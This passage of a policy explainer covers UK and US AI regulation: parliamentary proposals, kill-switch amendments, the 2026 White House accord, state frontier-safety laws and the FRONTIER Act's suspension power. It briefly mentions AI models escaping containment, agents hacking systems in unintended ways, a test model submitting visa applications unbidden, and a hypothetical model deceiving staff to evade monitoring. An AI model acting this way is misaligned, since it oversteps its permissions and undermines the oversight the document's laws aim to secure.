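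The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. One practical reason to separate testing from enforcement is that companies now let UK AISI examine their models voluntarily, and they might be less open if it could also punish them. They might still become less open if they knew its findings would go to a regulator. The committee would address this by giving the regulator legal powers, so that oversight no longer depends on companies' goodwill.

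The committee's economic argument is that people and businesses, especially small firms that cannot check a model themselves, will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure covers AI as a whole, and the committee's summary does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation. Still, the government's own example of the accountancy firm paying for a distant developer's mistake suggests that clearer liability would make some firms more willing to buy AI.

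The most obvious drawback would be delays to model releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Developers therefore already hold some models back from Britain, even though it has no AI law. The EU does have an AI Act, so the difference of four percentage points gives a very rough idea of how much a British act might add. The comparison could easily mislead, because the two markets also differ in other ways.

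A British regulator could also keep a model off the British market far more easily than it could pause a training run in America. It would therefore do more to protect British users from a dangerous product than to protect anyone from an accident in a Californian laboratory.

### The human rights committee's proposal

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for an AI bill two months earlier, for partly different reasons. It was concerned about privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions that affect them. According to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*, the committee said that the laws that could apply to AI focus on its users, not its designers, and that regulators lack the power to test systems before release.

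Its bill would impose stricter duties on higher-risk systems and ban some uses that are incompatible with human rights. It would require transparency at every stage from design to use. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

This would help more in the case of the rejected job applicant than in that of the laboratory with the escaping agent. *Guardrails for Growth* focuses more on the laboratory's kind of case, although its liability proposals would also help the applicant. A single act could cover everything, but a broad AI bill can stall, as happened when ministers held theirs back to include copyright. An act covering only frontier developers would be quicker to write and would fill the larger gap.

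The government has also resisted a single regulator for cyber security. Lord Birt proposed an amendment to create an Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought the bill left out too much of the economy, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for UK AISI.

Sobel proposed an amendment letting ministers shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Control AI supported this "kill switch". The government rejected it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch would need international agreement to work. That is true of a model with copies in several countries, but less so of a system that runs only in a British data centre. The government would still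 need a legal power to turn that system off.

### The government's position

Narayan does not rule out legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech on 12 October, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. In a written statement the same day, he told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products, which is also the committee's main argument for a regulator. In the speech, he urged companies to avoid releasing systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but the committee wants somebody to be able to stop such releases.

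Most of the measures he announced were about defence. Officials in two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments' software, and he urgently extended that work. He also said officials were planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits, came about six weeks later. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, payments continued and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the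 previous six months combined. Better detection or reporting may explain some of that increase.

The AI clause would probably not have covered this attack, because it is meant for accidents. If people used AI tools to break into the department, they had not lost control of the tools. Better defences would address deliberate attacks more directly than the clause would.

At the same hearing Burnham read from UK AISI's letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then called for international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out:

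- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with uses in science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes the G20 countries will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". The Manchester summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. UK AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the earlier G20 meeting in Miami.

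The guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks correspond closely to weaknesses the Commons committee listed. Parliament could require both from any developer that sells to British customers, without waiting for the G20. Burnham has set a date for the international agreement but not for a British AI bill, so in practice the agreement comes first.

This order makes sense because other countries' agreement would help with training runs that British law cannot easily reach. In Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, Ben Lake, who led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November, makes the related point that AI systems are not confined by national borders. A British act might also drive away companies that would have accepted the same duties if they applied everywhere. The main objection is that Trump does not want international guardrails,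 so Britain could wait a year and get either nothing or a statement too vague to enforce.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objects that developers face no new obligation. That is true of their ordinary work, because the AI clause would not require a developer to test a model, report a near miss or isolate an experiment before something went wrong, though it might have to answer questions afterwards. Narayan came closest to replying in his October statement, where he called his measures "just the first steps on a longer journey".

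Even if leaders agreed to the Manchester Compact at the November 2027 summit, Parliament would have to pass an act before anyone could compel a developer in Britain to follow it. International agreements do not by themselves create duties for companies in the UK, and G20 declarations are not legally binding even on governments.

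## How has US federal policy changed since 2023?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that legally required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the US government, a duty Britain has never imposed. Donald Trump removed the requirement on his first day back in office. Since then, federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary agreements with the companies, while the administration has tried to stop states from writing stricter rules.

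### The 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* sets them out. The companies promised to:

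- test models before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated content
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- research harms such as bias and loss of privacy
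- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

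### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training runs, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report the cluster.

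The order would have only just covered a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. If red-team tests had shown that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, its developer would have had to report the result. The developer could still have released the model the next day, because the order gave nobody the power to stop a release.

Biden needed a statute to impose a duty on private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industrial production for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal is a crime.

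The scope of this power depends on what counts as "national defense". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes the Act's definition, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". A model that can help design weapons or attack a power grid arguably fits that definition. The opposing argument was that Congress had in mind supplies like steel and ammunition, which are very different from a general-purpose chatbot. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

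Trump could end the reporting duty in a day because the Act permits a president to collect this information but doesn't require it. Developers had to report only because Biden had told the Department of Commerce to use the power, so the duty ended when Trump withdrew that instruction. The Act itself stayed in force.

A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal to repeal it, consider the public's comments and defend its reasons in court if somebody sues. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office.

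### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) recounts. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". It directed officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

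The administration gave two main reasons. It said Biden's requirements were burdensome and would hold back innovation, and that the US was in a race with China that it had to win. The argument about China gained support when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and surprisingly capable model, on the day of Trump's inauguration.

The argument about cost is weak against the reporting duty, which applied to a handful of very rich companies that were already running most of the tests. It is stronger against the whole order, which gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks on subjects from immigration to civil rights. The argument about China would justify removing a rule that slowed American developers down, but having to send test results to the government would hardly have slowed them.

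The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, aimed to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and extend American influence abroad. It directed agencies that award discretionary funding to consider whether a state's AI rules might waste it. Three executive orders came with the plan, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). They sped up the construction of data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were accurate, objective and ideologically neutral.

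The plan addressed safety, but largely as a matter of national security. It recommended testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and it supported research into how models work and how people can control them. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), another law firm's summary, also describes export controls, protection of intellectual property and security screening as central tools. Britain made a similar change in emphasis the same year, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

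### The Paris summit

Before the action plan came out, France hosted an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit ended with an international statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the US and the UK both refused.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text did not give enough practical clarity about global governance or deal properly with the harder questions of national security. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following the US.

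The US explained its position mostly through Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, criticised Europe's rules on technology companies, and said worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

Going by their stated reasons, Britain wanted a more specific declaration, and the US was wary of international regulation in general. British ministers were also reportedly delaying their AI bill that month to stay aligned with Washington. The same concern probably played a part in Paris, but the British explanation is at least consistent with what came later, since Burnham has proposed fairly specific international guardrails and Trump doesn't want any.

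### The campaign against state laws

With Biden's order gone, the main binding rules on AI developers in the US came from the states. The Trump administration argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down. Congress at first declined to block state rules, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump tried again to curb state AI laws by executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to the money in a $42 billion federal broadband programme that isn't needed for building networks.

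On 20 March 2026 the administration returned to Congress with *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made recommendations for a federal law. It advised Congress against creating a new body to make AI rules and preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, as British ministers had chosen to do in their white paper three years earlier. It also asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace state laws, an issue the British white paper did not have to address.

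On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to the draft, such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, even though the statute never mentions state law.

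The theory comes from Trump's order and relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose a model scores job applicants, and a state law makes its developer adjust the scores to avoid discrimination. If the original scores were accurate, the administration argues, the state is forcing the developer to deceive its customers. The argument depends on that accuracy, and a model that marks women down for career gaps may not accurately measure how well they would do the job.

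### Can anyone but Congress displace a state law?

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, has opposed each of these steps. According to Broadband Breakfast, he wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC also told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt them.

An executive order is only an instruction to officials, so it can't displace a state law without an Act of Congress behind it. An agency regulation can sometimes displace one, but only if it is within the power Congress gave the agency. The FTC's policy statement is weaker than a regulation because it only announces how the agency reads the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so a court could disagree with the FTC.

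The administration's best reply is that Order 14365 doesn't itself strike down any state law. It directs government lawyers to argue in court that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and judges can strike down a law on either ground. The constitutional argument is that a state regulating AI ends up regulating trade across the whole country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. The statutory argument is weakened by the lack of a federal AI statute for state laws to conflict with.

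Butler seems to have the better legal case, though no court had ruled on the administration's theory by the end of November 2026. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's act, but in May, before any judgment, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, but it's hard to say how much the federal pressure added, because the governor had had doubts about the original law since he signed it and companies had lobbied against it for two years.

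The Justice Department has since merged its AI litigation work into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. Its remit also includes fraud and the misuse of AI by foreign states. Congress could settle the dispute over state AI laws by statute, and a bipartisan House bill is now being rewritten to preempt only the weaker state laws.

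### The return of federal review

By spring 2026 the administration had become more worried about what frontier models could do, especially in hacking. In May its testing institute, CAISI, signed new agreements to evaluate models before their release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before they reach the public.

PPC Land describes this as a full circle, 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, but the two orders work quite differently. Biden's made developers report their tests but did not have the government examine each model before release, whereas Trump's allows the government to examine a model, but only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, the order covers too few models,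 or reviews are too short to find the risks.

The administration then kept the review framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). The government acted much more forcefully in June, when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

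### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Its name is confusing because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The accord therefore covers existing frontier models as well as the hypothetical systems usually called superintelligence. In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term.

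The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The main part is four "layers of controls and audits".

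First, each company will have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned with their developers' intentions. The monitoring covers training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents did in July.

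Second, each company will give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.

Third, it will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company decides that its test environment needs only a basic firewall, the auditor can confirm that the firewall is running, but the accord does not require anyone to assess whether a basic firewall is enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

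Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company deals with what they find. This lets safety staff bypass a chief executive who is rushing to release a model. How much it helps will depend on the board. At a company controlled by one shareholder, such as Meta, directors may find it hard to insist that the company act on the findings.

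The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk violating antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A statute could protect companies more clearly when they cooperate on safety, but the accord says only that "it may make sense" over time to turn its steps into law.

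Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. It sets no penalty for breaking a promise and requires no published audits or incident reports. Trump called it "morally binding", and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In theory, the FTC might treat a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord as deceiving its customers, but that would be an indirect and uncertain way to enforce it.

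### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary for research Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. When the group began, the White House had released nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

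Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models.

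Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and that Michael is building a system through which laboratories would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

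The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account, despite the warning's tough tone. Without new laws or rules, a company that reports an incident late does not break any federal rule specific to AI. It may still worry about annoying officials who buy its products and control its exports.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to meet and review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the one for the standards. That is a small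 problem if the auditors help to shape the standards, but it shows how much of the system the companies still had to build when they signed.

### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

Five of the six companies that signed the accord had already made voluntary safety commitments to Biden. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so in July 2023, and Nvidia in September. The sixth, xAI, had not. Microsoft and Amazon made the earlier commitments but did not sign the accord.

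| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage covered | Before release | Training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Role for the board | None | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Public reports on models | Yes | No |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes | No |
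| Protection of unreleased models from theft | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Sharing risk information with governments | Yes | Not in the text; the Super Intelligence Force is building a reporting system |
| Legal force | None | None |

The accord is better on corporate governance than the 2023 commitments. Each company now has to find an auditor and name the directors who will receive the reports, which answers part of the question O'Brien and Miller raised in 2023. The accord also covers training, when a model can already do damage. But outsiders will learn less from it. The 2023 commitments required companies to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, whereas under the accord an auditor could find serious failures that nobody outside the company ever hears about.

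The bigger difference is probably in what each government planned to do next. Biden's commitments led to a legal reporting duty within about three months. Clayton has said his group will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some of the companies have asked for it.

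## What do US states require, and what might Congress add?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. These laws require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but a company doesn't need a state's permission to train or release a model. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add outside audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. As introduced, it would also stop the states from enforcing most of their own rules.

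### The bill that California vetoed

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which was much stricter than anything now in force. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

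The bill's final text required developers to take reasonable care. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, describes the bill as imposing strict liability (liability without fault), which is a harsher standard.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it classified models by size and cost, when a small model making critical decisions could be more dangerous than a large one answering simple questions. British ministers had reasoned similarly a year earlier, and neither argument accounts for accidents that happen in a laboratory.

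Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote a weaker bill along those lines, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 works mainly by making a company's own promises binding. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, but has much weaker grounds for one if the company never promised a good test.

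The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. This protection matters because employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken its framework.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have forbidden releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

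| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds as California |
| What a developer must publish | Its safety plan, with redactions | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
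| Deadline for an ordinary incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm, 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 2025, with audits from 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

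The fines are small for the companies they apply to. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face intrusion physically hurt nobody, so that part of the law would not have required a report. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

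### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois passed SB 315 in spring 2026. Like the other two laws, it covers safety frameworks and incidents. Its main addition is an independent audit, which California dropped after SB 1047 and New York removed from the RAISE Act during drafting. Under SB 53, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it has followed its framework, a weakness that an audit addresses.

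AI auditors have little equivalent to the professional exams, licences and long history of lawsuits that keep accountants qualified and careful. California's two 2026 laws deal with this problem.

The version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025 would let AI developers seek certification from private organisations that the state has approved to assess models. Certified developers would have some protection against lawsuits over harm from those models. This would encourage companies to accept outside scrutiny without forcing them to. But companies may look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme's success would depend heavily on how strictly the state approves and supervises these organisations.

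The 2025 version of AB 1405 required individual auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill's 2025 version required developers to commission an audit.

### One company in three states

Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It offers the model in all three states. In 2027 its main duties in California are to:

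- publish its safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any major change with reasons within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
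- send the same office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months
- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish those who use it

In New York it must:

- file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and its main owners, and contribute to the office's costs
- publish a framework and model reports, as in California
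- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours

Illinois's SB 315 should also take effect in 2027, because Illinois acts that pass by the end of May normally take effect the following January. The bill requires the company to meet similar duties on frameworks and incidents, and to arrange an independent audit.

Most of this work overlaps, so the company can write one framework that satisfies all three states. Suppose it learns on Monday 1 March that its model has been deceiving staff to avoid monitoring, in a way that both California and New York treat as a critical incident. New York's report is due on Thursday 4 March and California's on 16 March, so the company will write the New York report first and reuse it for California. The extra cost is modest for a company of this size, but it would grow if ten more states passed laws with different definitions.

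### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, including the frontier laws and a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce and cyber security, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

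On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It blocks state rules on fewer subjects than the draft did, but the block has no end date. It also leaves out protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, criticised that omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

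The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in every tier have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill's financial tests cover the previous three years.

| | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No money test | Report on each new model it releases; report critical incidents |
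| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test covers start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much, which California's $500 million revenue test can miss. But a laboratory with almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. If it used its model only internally, it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework.

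A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This would be stricter than state law, which mostly lets each company decide how ambitious its framework will be.

A compliance audit, like the one in the White House accord, checks only whether a company is doing what it promised. The licensed organisation that assesses a very large developer would also have to judge whether those promises are good enough. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not withhold bad findings.

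A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass. Many people would be uncomfortable with that result, because the benefits go largely to the company and its customers while the whole public bears the risk. Both estimates would also be very uncertain, and the company would have a strong incentive to estimate the benefits optimistically.

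The licensed organisations would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed. Without this immunity, perhaps nobody would take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt the firm. But immunity also gives assessors less reason to be careful, so the bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence and on rules that keep assessors independent of the AI industry.

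Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents than in California, and sooner. They would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not it hurt anybody. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have required a report, even though one of the models was for internal use only. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report that arrives 30 days late could cost $30 million.

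State attorneys general could also enforce these rules if they opted in. Trahan's office had defended the same arrangement in the June draft, arguing in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that it stops the federal government being "a single point of failure". State enforcement would be useful under a president who did not want to enforce the act, but a federal case against a company would pause a state's case over the same violations.

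### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". SB 53 has no comparable provision, and even SB 1047 relied on the attorney general going to court. For an open-weight model, the Secretary would have to act before release.

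The Secretary would normally first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too immediate. A provisional order could then take effect at once. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days.

To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional one ran out. The final order would last 90 days, so a model could stay suspended for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to lift the order early if the developer met the conditions in it. Such an order would pause one company's model rather than the whole industry.

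Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. A developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but would mostly have to wait to challenge a provisional one. That is a serious restriction on a company that might lose 45 days of sales because of a mistake, but it is hard to avoid in an emergency power, since a court case could easily outlast the emergency.

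The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, had called it a serious problem for the government to use laws that weren't designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process. In June 2026, officials used export controls against two Anthropic models, which shows how much they can do without a dedicated law. The bill might not prevent a repeat, because officials could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

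Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. His AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

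### What would happen to the state laws?

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have frozen state rules without providing federal rules to replace them. The Senate version used federal broadband money to put pressure on states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed removing the moratorium after she gave up on negotiating a shorter one. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, voted to remove it once he was sure to lose.

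The FRONTIER Act is far narrower than that moratorium. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those on fraud. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside those three areas.

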